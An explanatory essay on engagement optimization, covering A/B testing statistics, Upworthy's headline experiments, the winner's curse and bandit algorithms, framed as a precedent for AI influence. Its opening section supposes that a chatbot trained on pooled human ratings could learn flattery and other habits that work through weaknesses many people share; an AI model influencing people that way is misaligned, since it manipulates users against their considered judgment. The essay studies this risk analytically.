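# Engagement Optimization and A/B Testing as Precedents for Population-Level Manipulation by AI

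## How can an experiment find what moves people without understanding them?

Engagement optimization is the practice of adjusting a product so that people use it more, as measured by things a computer can count, such as clicks, time spent, replies, reactions, and return visits. Its basic tool is the A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their average responses. From about 2010, publishers such as Upworthy tested headlines this way, and social platforms tested the rules that order their feeds. Both kept whichever version drew the larger response.

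The people running these tests did not need to know why a version won or anything about a particular reader. This is why the tests matter as a precedent for artificial intelligence. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses pooled ratings from many people to make highly rated answers more likely. A chatbot trained this way might acquire habits that work on most people, such as flattery, without any information about the person using it. Such influence would be population-level manipulation if it worked through weaknesses that many people share and did not serve their considered judgment. How far the comparison holds depends first on how A/B testing works.

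### From coupons to search engines

Advertisers chose messages by counting responses long before the web. *Scientific Advertising*, by the American copywriter Claude Hopkins (1923), describes how mail-order firms put coded coupons in their advertisements to trace each reply to the ad that produced it. For one five-dollar article, replies to three men's ads cost 85 cents, $14.20 and 41 cents each. The man who wrote the $14.20 ad had thought it better than the first. Hopkins reckoned that an advertiser's judgment was often wrong nine times in ten, and his remedy was to "let the thousands decide what the millions will do" by running a small campaign before a large one.

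Hopkins lacked random assignment. When he could not trace replies, he compared towns, which differed in more than their advertising. *The Entry of Randomized Assignment into the Social Sciences* (Jamison, 2019) traces the first practical use of random assignment to an 1835 trial of homeopathic medicine. Researchers in agriculture, clinical medicine, educational psychology and social policy took it up within a few years of one another in the 1920s. Direct-mail marketers, meanwhile, developed their own designs for comparing many things at once. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (2000) gives an example of a mailing to 18,000 names, split into 12 cells of about 1,500 to test three mailing lists and four creative packages together. It also warns that the difference between 50 and 51 responses is not credible.

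On the web, all of this became easy. Software can assign visitors at random, log what they do and swap one version for another without printing anything. Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000, on how many search results to show per page, but slow loading spoiled the results. By 2012, Amazon, eBay, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were all using such tests, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012). Microsoft alone now runs 100,000 a year. Ron Kohavi, who founded Microsoft's experimentation team, co-wrote much of the standard literature, including *Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Longbotham and colleagues, 2009), a survey that practitioners long used as a manual.

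### One test, step by step

The best-known commercial success comes from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020), describes it in detail. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the title line of the ads on the results page by joining it to the first line of text below. Nobody thought much of the idea, and it sat in the backlog for more than six months until a developer noticed how little code it needed and set it up as an experiment.

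The software randomly assigned each user to the old layout or the new one (the two "arms" of the experiment). Users who came back later saw the same version. Random assignment makes two large groups alike, on average, in everything but the layout, including age, mood, what they came to look for, and connection speed. If the groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the layout is the cause.

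Next, the software logged what people did and computed metrics for each arm, in this case chiefly revenue, but also measures of how people were using the site. The estimated effect is the difference between the two arms' averages. A company ships the new version to everybody if the gain is too large to attribute to chance and nothing else the company cares about has got worse.

Within hours of the experiment's start, an alarm went off for implausibly high revenue. Such alarms usually indicate a bug, such as double billing, but this increase was real. Revenue had risen by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, with no significant harm to the main measures of user experience. Bing was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change had an effect that large only once every few years.

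### How many people a test needs

Most effects are far smaller, so chance is the main difficulty. Suppose a publisher shows one headline to 1,000 people and a rival headline to another 1,000, and the true click-through rates (the share of people shown an item who click on it) are 1.5% and 1.8%. The publisher should expect 15 and 18 clicks, but chance typically moves each count by about four in either direction, so the worse headline will often get more clicks.

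The standard rule of thumb for the number of viewers needed in each arm is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

where p is the click-through rate and δ is the smallest difference the experimenter wants to be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. Experimenters call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time, which sets the bar at 1.96 standard errors from zero (the standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured gap). They also want a real effect to clear that bar 80% of the time, a probability known as the power of the test, and for that the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar. The standard error of the gap between two arms is √(2p(1 − p)/n). Set δ equal to 2.8 of these, solve for n, and the constant is 2 × 2.8², or a little under 16.

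For the two headlines, δ is 0.003 and p, the midpoint of their rates, is 0.0165. The formula gives 16 × 0.0165 × 0.9835 / 0.000009, or about 29,000 viewers per arm. Because the formula divides by δ², detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many people.

A move from 1.5% to 1.8% is a relative improvement of 20%, which is very large for an A/B test. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) draws on tens of thousands of tests and puts the typical relative effect under 1%. In one of its worked examples, detecting a 2% relative improvement on a click-through rate of about 7% takes roughly 520,000 users per arm, so only organizations with very large audiences can detect effects this small.

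### Why winners disappoint

In a test that is too small, real effects usually go undetected, and those that reach significance are overestimated. If each of the two earlier headlines has 1,000 viewers, the standard error of the gap is about 0.57 percentage points, so the measured gap must reach 1.1 points to count as significant. The true gap is 0.3 points, so a significant win for the better headline would overstate its advantage by a factor of almost four or more.

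Choosing the arm with the best score has a similar result even when nobody computes significance. Suppose ten headlines all have a true click-through rate of 1.5%, and each is shown to 1,000 people. The highest score among the ten will average about 2.1%, an apparent improvement of 40% due entirely to chance. This is the winner's curse: selection favors lucky arms, so the winner's score tends to exceed its later performance. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes this from picking the wrong arm. With ten equally good headlines, the overestimate is large, but the choice does no harm because no other headline was better. An editor can therefore choose sensibly many times and still be badly wrong about how much the choices achieved.

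In 2023 the marketing researchers Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons raised click-through by 55% in an A/B test with 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites, each time with over two thousand times as many users, and estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. Those three tests were part of a wider replication project. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues, 2026) reports eight large tests from the project, covering four popular design changes, including rounded buttons. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

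The same error can lead a company to overrate its own teams. Ryan Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, written at Amazon, shows that judging product teams by the measured effects of the features they launched can significantly overstate what the teams contributed. Bing's search-relevance team dealt with this by testing each successful idea again and crediting only the second result. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large replication studies prohibitively expensive and offers a statistical correction instead. Reports of huge gains from tiny changes therefore deserve suspicion, and the Bing ad-title result is credible largely because Microsoft replicated it several times.

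### Selection without an explanation

After the exaggeration is removed, many small gains remain. Airbnb's search team ran 250 experiments over a year and a half and raised conversion, the share of visitors who go on to book, by 6% in total. The average successful experiment contributed 0.3%, which implies that only about twenty of the 250 succeeded.

Failure rates like this are normal. About a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve, and at Bing and Google the figure was closer to 10 to 20%. People are poor at predicting which ideas will work, but they only have to supply candidates for testing. A team that is right one time in ten and runs a thousand reliable tests will find about a hundred improvements, and it doesn't need to know what they have in common.

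Natural selection works in a similar way. Variants differ, those that do better in their surroundings persist, and the next round of variation starts from them. No one has to explain why they succeeded. Some experimenters even call the metric a "fitness function". Unlike in natural selection, though, people write the variants, usually with some idea in mind, and a manager picks the metric. Hopkins told copywriters to picture a typical buyer, so a good deal of human insight went into what he tested. Still, both processes tend to get stuck. Keeping one small improvement after another leads to a version that no small change can improve, even if a quite different design would do much better.

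Experimenters admit they have little theory. In HackerNoon's *An interview with Ronny Kohavi on trustworthy experiments*, Kohavi compared existing models of online behavior to alchemy and said that attempts to generalize from thousands of experiments had limited success. He gave the example of someone typing "taxi" into a search engine. That person may want a cab, the Uber app, an old television series or news of a collision. The engineers cannot tell which, but they don't need to, because an experiment averages over all those intentions and they still learn which ranking leads more people to a useful result.

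A/B tests reveal population-level regularities, tendencies that hold on average across many people and that anyone can use without knowing who has them. A model of an individual, by contrast, uses facts about one reader to predict how that reader will respond. In the headline example, the better version brings three extra clicks per thousand viewers. More than 98 in every 100 people ignore it, and the result doesn't indicate who the extra three are. Yet a publisher with ten million viewers gains 30,000 clicks. A plain A/B test does need some identifier for each user, but only to keep showing that person the same version.

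### What the average leaves out

Very different effects can produce the same average. A gain of 0.3 points may mean that everyone became slightly more likely to click. It may also mean that half the audience became more likely by a full point and the other half less likely by 0.4, so the publisher has shipped a version that puts off half its readers. Tests commonly last only a week or two, and Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, caution that people may at first react to a change because it is new, or resist it because they are used to the old way. They recommend running such tests until the response settles. On social networks, people in one group can also influence people in the other, which distorts the comparison.

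Experimenters also have to choose what to count. A company may want customers who stay for years, and a reader may want to be well informed, but a two-week log records neither. Experimenters therefore optimize a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. Hopkins already knew that an ad might bring in many worthless replies, so he judged ads by cost per customer instead of cost per reply. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that if engineers make a search engine worse, people have to type more queries to find an answer. Judged by short-term market share, the damage would look like success, although users would eventually leave. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend counting how often people come back.

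The better measures are often noisier. The replication project of Vermeer and colleagues had a median of 2.4 million users per experiment, but it still could not measure effects on revenue per user or purchase rate in a practical amount of time, so it used clicks and items added to the shopping cart instead. Running a test for longer makes it more sensitive to changes in click-through rate, but not to changes in sessions per user. An experimenter who needs a clear answer by the end of the month therefore has a reason to prefer clicks.

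Companies try to limit the damage by combining several measures into one criterion, as Bing does when it weighs revenue against return visits, or by naming "guardrail" metrics that no launch may worsen. Both methods work only if someone thought to record the harm. For example, a headline can have the same click-through rate whether it satisfies or disappoints everyone who clicks on it.

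## What did Upworthy's headline tests find?

Companies rarely publish their A/B tests. The main exception is Upworthy, an American website that set out in 2012 to win large audiences for "stuff that matters", much of it about social issues. Its writers looked for material already online that they thought could be more popular, then repackaged it. In one early success, the founders took a video whose plain caption gave only the speaker's name and his subject, family, and retitled it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". It drew 17 million views. By the end of 2013, people were sharing Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined.

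### How Upworthy chose a headline

Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). They combined each headline with an image, and sometimes a line or two of text, into a "package" that served as one arm of the test. When someone opened a page on the site, the software picked a package at random, placed it beside or below the article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Click-through rates were low partly because some visitors never scrolled far enough to see the package.

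Editors watched the results on a dashboard and stopped the test when they felt they had seen enough. They usually published the package with the most clicks per viewer, though they sometimes chose a different one. If they disliked all the results, they wrote new packages and ran another test.

The statistics behind these decisions were loose. For *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) interviewed seven current and former employees and learned that nobody worked out in advance how many viewers a test needed. The dashboard displayed a score called "significance", but the score compared a package with earlier packages on the same pages, and the engineers kept changing the formula.

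### What one test could show

Matias and colleagues released an archive of 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015. The tests had 150,817 arms. The software assigned visitors to these arms about 538 million times, and visitors clicked 8.2 million times. The archive gives only totals for each arm, with no data on individual readers.

An average arm therefore had about 3,570 viewers and 54 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.5%. Chance alone typically moves a count of 54 by about seven in either direction. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, a test with arms this small can reliably detect a gap of about 0.8 percentage points, so one headline's click-through rate had to be more than 50% higher than the other's for the test to be likely to detect the difference. Many real tests had much smaller gaps. For one story, "1 Little Girl, 5 Cartoons, And 1 Heartbreaking Answer"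 had a click-through rate of 0.83%, and a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had 1.10%. If those arms were of average size, chance could easily account for the difference.

General tendencies in what people click on are smaller still. In the best-known result from the archive, an extra negative word raises the click-through rate by a relative 2.3%, or about one extra click in an average arm. To detect this effect reliably, a test would need just under two million viewers per arm, more than 500 times as many as Upworthy usually had.

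Pooling the tests solves this problem. Chance helps negative headlines in some tests and hurts them in others, so its effects largely cancel out over thousands of tests, while any real effect of negativity remains. Researchers could therefore find patterns in the archive that no editor could have seen on the dashboard.

With so much data, researchers could also have tried one idea after another until something looked significant. To discourage this, Matias and colleagues split the archive, letting researchers explore 4,873 tests freely but encouraging them to commit to hypotheses and methods before opening another 22,743. The two most prominent analyses of Upworthy's wording followed this procedure.

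### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues began with the 22,743 tests and dropped those that compared only images. This left 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with 205 million views. They counted positive and negative words using a standard dictionary, in which "wrong", "bad" and "awful" are negative and "love" and "beautiful" are positive. In their statistical model, they gave each story its own baseline, since some stories are more interesting than others, and adjusted for the headline's length, complexity and date.

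In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. At the average click-through rate of 1.39%, one negative word brings about three more clicks per 10,000 views. Upworthy presented itself as a source of positive news, and its writers used positive words slightly more often than negative ones.

Robertson and colleagues call the effect causal, but that claim needs some care because Upworthy randomly assigned readers to whole headlines rather than randomly inserting negative words into otherwise identical ones. A writer who uses "awful" may change the rest of the headline too, and the model can adjust only for measured differences. The dictionary is also crude. For instance, it counts "pretty" as a positive word even in "pretty bad", and its scores correlated only modestly (about 0.3) with people's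 ratings of the headlines.

The results for separate emotions were more mixed. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would attract clicks and that words of joy would repel them. As predicted, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of sad words raised the odds of a click by 0.7%, and the same increase in joyful words lowered them by 0.9%. But angry words had no detectable effect, and fearful words lowered the odds by 0.7%. Earlier research had linked anger and fear to what people share online. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people share in public, where their reputation is at stake, but click in private. If so, "negativity" is too broad a term for what attracts clicks, and a publisher who optimizes for shares would learn different habits from one who optimizes for clicks.

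Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analyzed 43,932 Upworthy headlines and found that negative language and language that brings group identities to mind each increase clicks, and that their effects add together.

### Pronouns, length and simple words

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair for the same story with the same image, to find which features distinguished the headline with the higher click-through rate. The results can be expressed as the odds that one headline will have the higher rate when the two differ in only one measured feature.

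| Feature that only one of the two headlines has | Chance that it gets the higher click-through rate |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56% |
| "he", "she" or "it" | 55% |
| A negative word | 54% |
| "a" or "an" | 53% |
| "they" or "them" | 52% |
| Greater length | 52% |
| "you" or "your" | 51% (not significant) |
| "the" | 51% (not significant) |
| A positive word | 49% (not significant) |
| "we" or "us" | 46% |

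Gligorić and colleagues found no reliable benefit from addressing the reader as "you", although earlier work had suggested it would help. Headlines about a particular "I" or "she" did better, while those with "we" did worse than headlines with no pronoun. Long headlines won more often than short ones, even though research on Twitter had favored brevity.

Gligorić and colleagues also did not confirm the penalty for positive words that Robertson and colleagues reported from the same archive. One reason may be that their method records only which headline won, not by how much, so it is less sensitive to small effects. Both analyses found an effect of negative words, so that finding is better supported.

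Evidence from Upworthy on simple wording is also mixed. Robertson and colleagues found slightly more clicks for less complex headlines, while Gligorić and colleagues found no effect of readability. *Reading dies in complexity* analyzed Upworthy's tests along with 7,371 headline tests that *The Washington Post*, which has a very different style, ran between March 2021 and December 2022. It found that simpler wording won more clicks at both, though the effects were very small.

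Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, tested a broader set of textual cues that psychologists or industry advisers had said would matter. They checked with human judges that their software measured the cues correctly, and looked at which ones changed click-through in Upworthy's tests. The cues did matter as a group, but the research and the advice often failed to predict whether a given cue would raise or lower click-through.

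Upworthy itself had little theory about what made something go viral. Banerjee and Urminsky opened an early draft of their paper by quoting the company's editorial director, Sara Critchfield, on how to do it: "this is not a question for me, this is a question for God". They saw little evidence that any firm had used its experiments to discover general principles. Companies ran tests to choose individual headlines, and seldom varied one feature at a time, which would have shown them why a headline won.

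### How little the general rules explain

These tendencies are poor guides to which headline will win. A model that Gligorić and colleagues built from their features picked the better headline in 54% of pairs not used to train it, compared with 50% expected by chance. Even among the pairs with the widest gaps in click-through rate, accuracy peaked at 58%. Part of the problem is that Upworthy's tests were small, so the worse headline sometimes scored higher by chance, which no model can predict.

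Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*, reached a similar conclusion from 140,918 tests on 293 news sites between 2015 and 2020. The data came from Chartbeat, which sells headline-testing software. Their model also did only modestly better than its baseline, and they concluded that any particular way of writing headlines has little effect. In the median test, however, the winning headline's click-through rate was 23% above the test's average.

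This is partly a vendor's account of its own product. DeWilde worked at Chartbeat during the study, and the analysis excluded every test in which Chartbeat's system had not declared a winner. The 23% is an average over tests selected for having a large measured gap, so the winner's curse will have inflated it. The conclusion about headline rules also suits a company that sells testing, since publishers who cannot rely on rules have to keep testing. But that conclusion is probably right, because it agrees with what Gligorić and colleagues found at Upworthy.

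The two findings are consistent if most of a headline's advantage comes from its particular story, moment and audience. An A/B test can capture that advantage even if it would never recur. Tendencies that hold across thousands of stories, such as negative words drawing more clicks, would then be only a small part of what makes testing effective.

### Curiosity gaps

Upworthy was best known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which withhold just enough to make people click. "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It" leaves both "she" and "it" unexplained. According to the psychological theory behind the style, people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge that they could fill. In laboratory experiments with trivia questions, people were most curious when they were about half sure of the answer, and less curious when they had no idea or already knew.

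Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether such headlines work. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) lists nine results from the laboratory and the field. Two favored curiosity headlines, three favored plain summaries, and four showed no clear difference. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that researchers had treated a headline's curiosity gap as either present or absent, when it varies by degree.

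Each headline's concreteness score was the average rating of its words on a five-point scale, where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Names of people, places and organizations also got 5. The scores agreed reasonably well with readers' own ratings (a correlation of 0.61). The comparison covered 8,977 sets of headlines, each set for the same story with the same image.

The effect of making a headline more concrete depended on how concrete the competing headlines were. In the least concrete set, the study's model predicts a click-through rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. In the most concrete set, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. Earlier experiments may have disagreed because they compared headlines at different levels of concreteness.

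Upworthy's headlines more often revealed too much than too little, despite the site's reputation for withholding details. More concrete headlines got fewer clicks in about half of the sets, while only 9% of sets had headlines so vague that more detail would have helped. The balance may be different elsewhere, because many of Upworthy's readers had arrived by clicking on headlines that withheld details.

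How curious a headline makes someone depends on the gap between the headline and what that person already knows, but people know enough of the same things that a certain degree of vagueness works on average.

A click is also a limited kind of influence. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning (2019)* reports two experiments that randomly assigned people to read clickbait or traditional headlines. One recruited people through Facebook ads aimed at those with a strong taste for clickbait, and the other used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. The experiments found no evidence that clickbait changed political polarization, trust or learning. Upworthy's archive can't confirm or contradict this finding, because it has no data on what readers thought, felt or remembered after clicking.

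### A fault in the randomization

Some years after the archive's release, the researchers Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson noticed that some of Upworthy's tests had shown their versions to unequal numbers of viewers. Those numbers should be nearly equal if software assigns visitors at random with equal chances.

Matias's team traced the imbalance to the period between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014. The probable cause was a cache, an outside service that stores copies of web pages so that a site does not have to build a new one for every visitor. Upworthy's software still picked a headline at random, but the cache seems to have saved the resulting page and shown it to everyone until the copy expired. Visitors in one period would then have seen one headline, and visitors in the next period the other. These groups can differ, for example if a celebrity story has just brought in that celebrity's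 fans. The size of the imbalance varied with the hour a test began, as this theory predicts, but the team could not confirm it because the cache's settings from that time were no longer available.

In December 2024, Matias, Munger and colleagues published a correction that identifies 7,004 suspect tests, or 22% of the archive, and advises researchers to exclude them from causal analyses. The team also contacted the seven groups that had published causal research using the archive. The groups repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their findings changed materially. Robertson and colleagues described their new results as nearly identical to the old ones, and Gligorić and colleagues found theirs almost indistinguishable.

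The findings held up because they were based on so many other tests. Upworthy's editors, however, chose each headline based only on its own test, so a faulty test could mislead them. The months with faulty tests include November 2013, when the site had 80 million visitors and was close to its peak, so it is hard to say how much of the company's most famous growth was due to testing.

### Do headline tricks wear out?

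Upworthy's headlines drew fewer clicks over time. Robertson and colleagues found that this decline was far larger than the effect of any wording. The odds of a click were 27% lower when a test ran one standard deviation later. The researchers suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers.

That is plausible, but the data do not show it directly. Upworthy randomized headlines but not dates, and its page layout, editorial practices and audience all changed between 2013 and 2015. The fall also applies to headlines of every kind, so people might have clicked less on everything in the sidebar while still preferring the negative headline to its rival. A better way to test whether a trick has lost its effect would be to check if its advantage over other headlines in the same test shrinks from year to year.

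Facebook's response did more visible damage. Much of Upworthy's audience came through Facebook, whose software had favored posts that drew many clicks. According to *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*, a summary from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, Facebook noticed that people spent less time with clickbait and adjusted its algorithm. Upworthy's methods were suited to drawing clicks, and they lost much of their value when Facebook gave more weight to other signals, such as comments and reading time. In 2016 Facebook announced a change aimed at headlines in Upworthy's style. By then Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley had publicly apologized, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Upworthy merged with another company, Good Worldwide, in 2017.

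Upworthy's headline style persisted after the company declined. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word per year, became more negative, and more often contained pronouns, verbs and question words such as "why" and "what". In 2000, roughly half of *The New York Times*'s headlines were noun phrases without a main verb, a form that is rare in clickbait and has since declined sharply. The changes appeared in left- and right-leaning outlets, and in outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality.

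Nickl and colleagues do not credit A/B testing with all of this. Online headlines also face more competition than printed ones and have more room. The spread of a style also doesn't prove that it still wins readers. In one earlier study, journalists who rewrote headlines for the web made them longer, although this brought no extra clicks. Writers copy the headlines they see, and they most often see those that have already attracted attention, so a style can spread through a whole industry, including newsrooms that never ran a test.

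## How do bandit algorithms automate the search?

Upworthy's editors divided each test's visitors about equally among the competing headlines until someone stopped the test. Many readers therefore saw weak headlines and passed by. A news site can't easily make up that loss later, because most stories go stale within a day or two. A bandit algorithm reduces the loss by shifting traffic toward the better-performing headlines, or "arms", while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must decide how long to keep trying them all before settling on one.

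### The price of finding out

Statisticians measure the waste as regret, the number of clicks a publisher loses on average by showing anything other than the best arm. If μ* is the true click-through rate of the best arm and μₜ is the true rate of the arm that viewer t sees, the regret after T viewers is

R(T) = (μ* − μ₁) + (μ* − μ₂) + … + (μ* − μ_T)

Suppose a million people will each see one of the two headlines from earlier, which have true click rates of 1.5% and 1.8%. Each showing of the weaker headline adds 0.003 clicks to the regret. A test with 1,000 viewers per arm loses only three clicks, but it has about a 30% chance of picking the wrong headline, which would then lose almost 3,000 more. A test with 29,000 viewers per arm will almost certainly pick the right one, but it loses 87 clicks. A publisher can't calculate the regret of a live test because the true rates are unknown. Researchers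 use regret to compare algorithms in theory and in simulations.

A publisher who always shows the headline with the best score so far (exploitation) may get stuck with one that was merely lucky, but continuing to try the others (exploration) means showing some readers weaker headlines. This tradeoff is unavoidable because a reader's response to one headline doesn't reveal how that reader would have responded to another.

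### Three ways to divide the traffic

Epsilon-greedy, the simplest rule, reserves a small share of traffic, ε, for exploration. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* uses 10% as its example. One viewer in ten sees a random headline, and the other nine see whichever has the highest click-through rate so far. This finds the best headline eventually, but the exploration never ends. With two headlines, half of the random tenth still see the weaker one, which loses about 150 clicks per million viewers even after the algorithm has found the winner. Programmers can reduce the loss by shrinking ε as data accumulate.

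Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms explore where they have the least data. They give each arm a score,

clicks/n + α√(ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the arm has appeared, t is the total for all arms, and α sets how much the algorithm explores. The first part is the arm's measured click-through rate. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as n grows. The next viewer sees the arm with the highest score.

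Suppose the two headlines have 15 and 18 clicks from 1,000 views each, and an editor has added a third, which has 2 clicks from 200 views. With α at 0.08, the scores are 2.20%, 2.50% and 2.57%. The third headline has the lowest measured rate, but the algorithm shows it next because it might still turn out to be good. If about ten more people see it without clicking, its score falls below that of the second headline. With a well-chosen bonus, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of viewers, and no algorithm can do better in general.

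Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson, explores by drawing random numbers. For each arm, the software keeps a probability curve over the possible click-through rates. If every rate was equally likely at the start, the curve after some data is the distribution

Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + views − clicks)

After the two headlines get 15 and 18 clicks from 1,000 views each, their curves are Beta(16, 986) and Beta(19, 983). The curves peak at 1.5% and 1.8% but overlap heavily. For the next viewer, the software draws one random click rate from each curve and shows the headline with the higher draw. It then adds the view, and the click if there is one, to that headline's counts.

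The second headline's draw is higher about 70% of the time, so it gets about 70% of the next views. That 70% is also the probability, given these counts, that the second headline is better. If each headline had 10,000 views and its click rate stayed the same, the probability would be 95%. As views accumulate, traffic gradually shifts toward the likely winner, and nobody has to decide when to end the test.

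### Two counts per arm

At this point the algorithm has stored four numbers: 15, 1,000, 18 and 1,000. Yelp's *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (2022) describes the company's bandit as a function a couple of lines long. The function needs only a starting assumption and the past observations of each arm.

Those numbers don't describe the readers or the headlines, and the same code could choose between button colors. Researchers who pooled Upworthy's tests found that negative words attract clicks, but a simple bandit can't learn this because it doesn't read the words, and it starts from zero with each new story. It can still direct millions of people to whichever headline more of them will click.

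Bandit algorithms still need data. With little traffic, a bandit can settle on the wrong arm after a run of bad luck, and it may then show the better arm too rarely to correct the mistake. The simple versions also assume that each arm's click-through rate stays fixed, but interest in a news story fades and the audience may change between breakfast and midnight.

### Where personalization begins

A contextual bandit also uses information about the person who has just arrived. The best-known early example is LinUCB, which Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed for Yahoo's front page. It shows the article a with the highest value of

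xᵀθ̂ₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the user. The weights θ̂ₐ come from a regression on the responses of earlier users who saw article a, so the first term predicts how likely this user is to click. The matrix Aₐ summarizes what kinds of users have already seen the article. The second term is the uncertainty bonus, which is large when few of those users resembled the current one.

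If x contains only the number 1 for every user, Aₐ is the article's views plus one, the predicted click-through rate is clicks/(views + 1), and the bonus is α/√(views + 1). The formula then again uses only two counts per arm, clicks and views. The method becomes personalized once x includes a number that differs between users.

Li and colleagues started with more than a thousand facts about each user, including gender, age band, location and past activity on Yahoo's sites, and reduced them to six numbers. Five measured how closely the user resembled each of five groups of people with similar tastes, and the sixth was the constant 1.

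To test the algorithms, they used a log of about 36 million events from one week in May 2009, in which Yahoo had shown visitors random articles from a pool chosen by editors. They replayed this log to each algorithm. If the algorithm picked the article that the visitor had seen, they counted the event and let the algorithm learn from it; otherwise they skipped it. Because the original choices were random, this method gives an unbiased estimate of how the algorithm would have performed live, if visits are independent of one another.

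An epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored user information drew about 60% more clicks than random selection, close to the most that any method could achieve without that information. LinUCB, which used it, drew 12.5% more clicks than the epsilon-greedy bandit and about 80% more than random selection. Roughly three-quarters of LinUCB's gain over random selection therefore required no knowledge of the individual.

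Even the remaining quarter owed little to tailoring for individuals. When Li and colleagues sorted users into the five groups and ran a separate UCB bandit in each, the gain over the simple bandit was 11.6%, almost as large as LinUCB's. Each of those bandits was still a population method, applied to a smaller group. Richer descriptions of users might have added more, but Li and colleagues chose a small set of user features partly because storing and retrieving more data would have taken too many resources.

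### Bandits in newsrooms

*The Washington Post* built a bandit called Bandito, described in Marshall's 2016 *Wall Street Journal* article, *Washington Post’s ‘Bandito’ Tool Optimizes Content For Clicks*. Editors entered versions of an article with different headlines, images and teaser text, and the software promoted the version that readers were clicking on. Arc XP's documentation for the tool, *Getting started with content testing and Bandito*, gives the example of an editor who guesses that "Team B Narrowly Defeated!" will draw more clicks than "Team A Wins Big Game!" and tests that guess with an experiment.

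Yahoo used to test headlines on its front page by giving each an equal share of traffic for a set period and then switching everyone to the winner. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes replacing this with a bandit that updates its traffic shares in batches. Publishers can now buy such tools, and Parse.ly's *How Headline Testing works* describes one that runs Thompson sampling on up to ten headlines per article.

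*The New York Times* also uses bandits to recommend articles. In a 2019 talk, *Algorithmic Recommendations at The New York Times*, the data scientist Anna Coenen said the company was using contextual bandits in multiple places. In AI Loves Data's *Using machine learning for content recommendations*, the newspaper's data science director said her team mainly judged algorithms by running them live and measuring changes in engagement, such as click-through rate.

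UXDX's *Data Science at The New York Times*, a summary of another talk, describes how the data team and editors agree on an outcome before designing an algorithm to improve it. A bandit acts on results as they come in, without the chance a fixed A/B test gives people to debate them first, so the main editorial decision is what the bandit should measure.

### Adding a language model's guess

A bandit that starts with no information about the headlines wastes views on weak ones. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) tested whether a language model could identify those headlines in advance, using 17,681 of Upworthy's headline tests. In a survey, people did no better than chance at picking the catchier of two headlines, even when the difference in click-through rate was statistically significant.

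Ye and colleagues then had models pick the best headline in each test, where random guessing was right 33% of the time. GPT-4 reached 40% with a few examples in its prompt. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, reached 47% after training on other Upworthy tests. These predictions were useful but a poor substitute for testing.

Their algorithm, LOLA, therefore gives the model's predictions to a bandit as if they were data. If the model predicts a click rate of 1.5%, LOLA treats this as 15 clicks from 1,000 imaginary viewers and adds real viewers as they arrive. It computes one UCB score from the combined data and another from the real data alone, then uses the lower one, so an overconfident prediction can't keep a bad headline in circulation for long.

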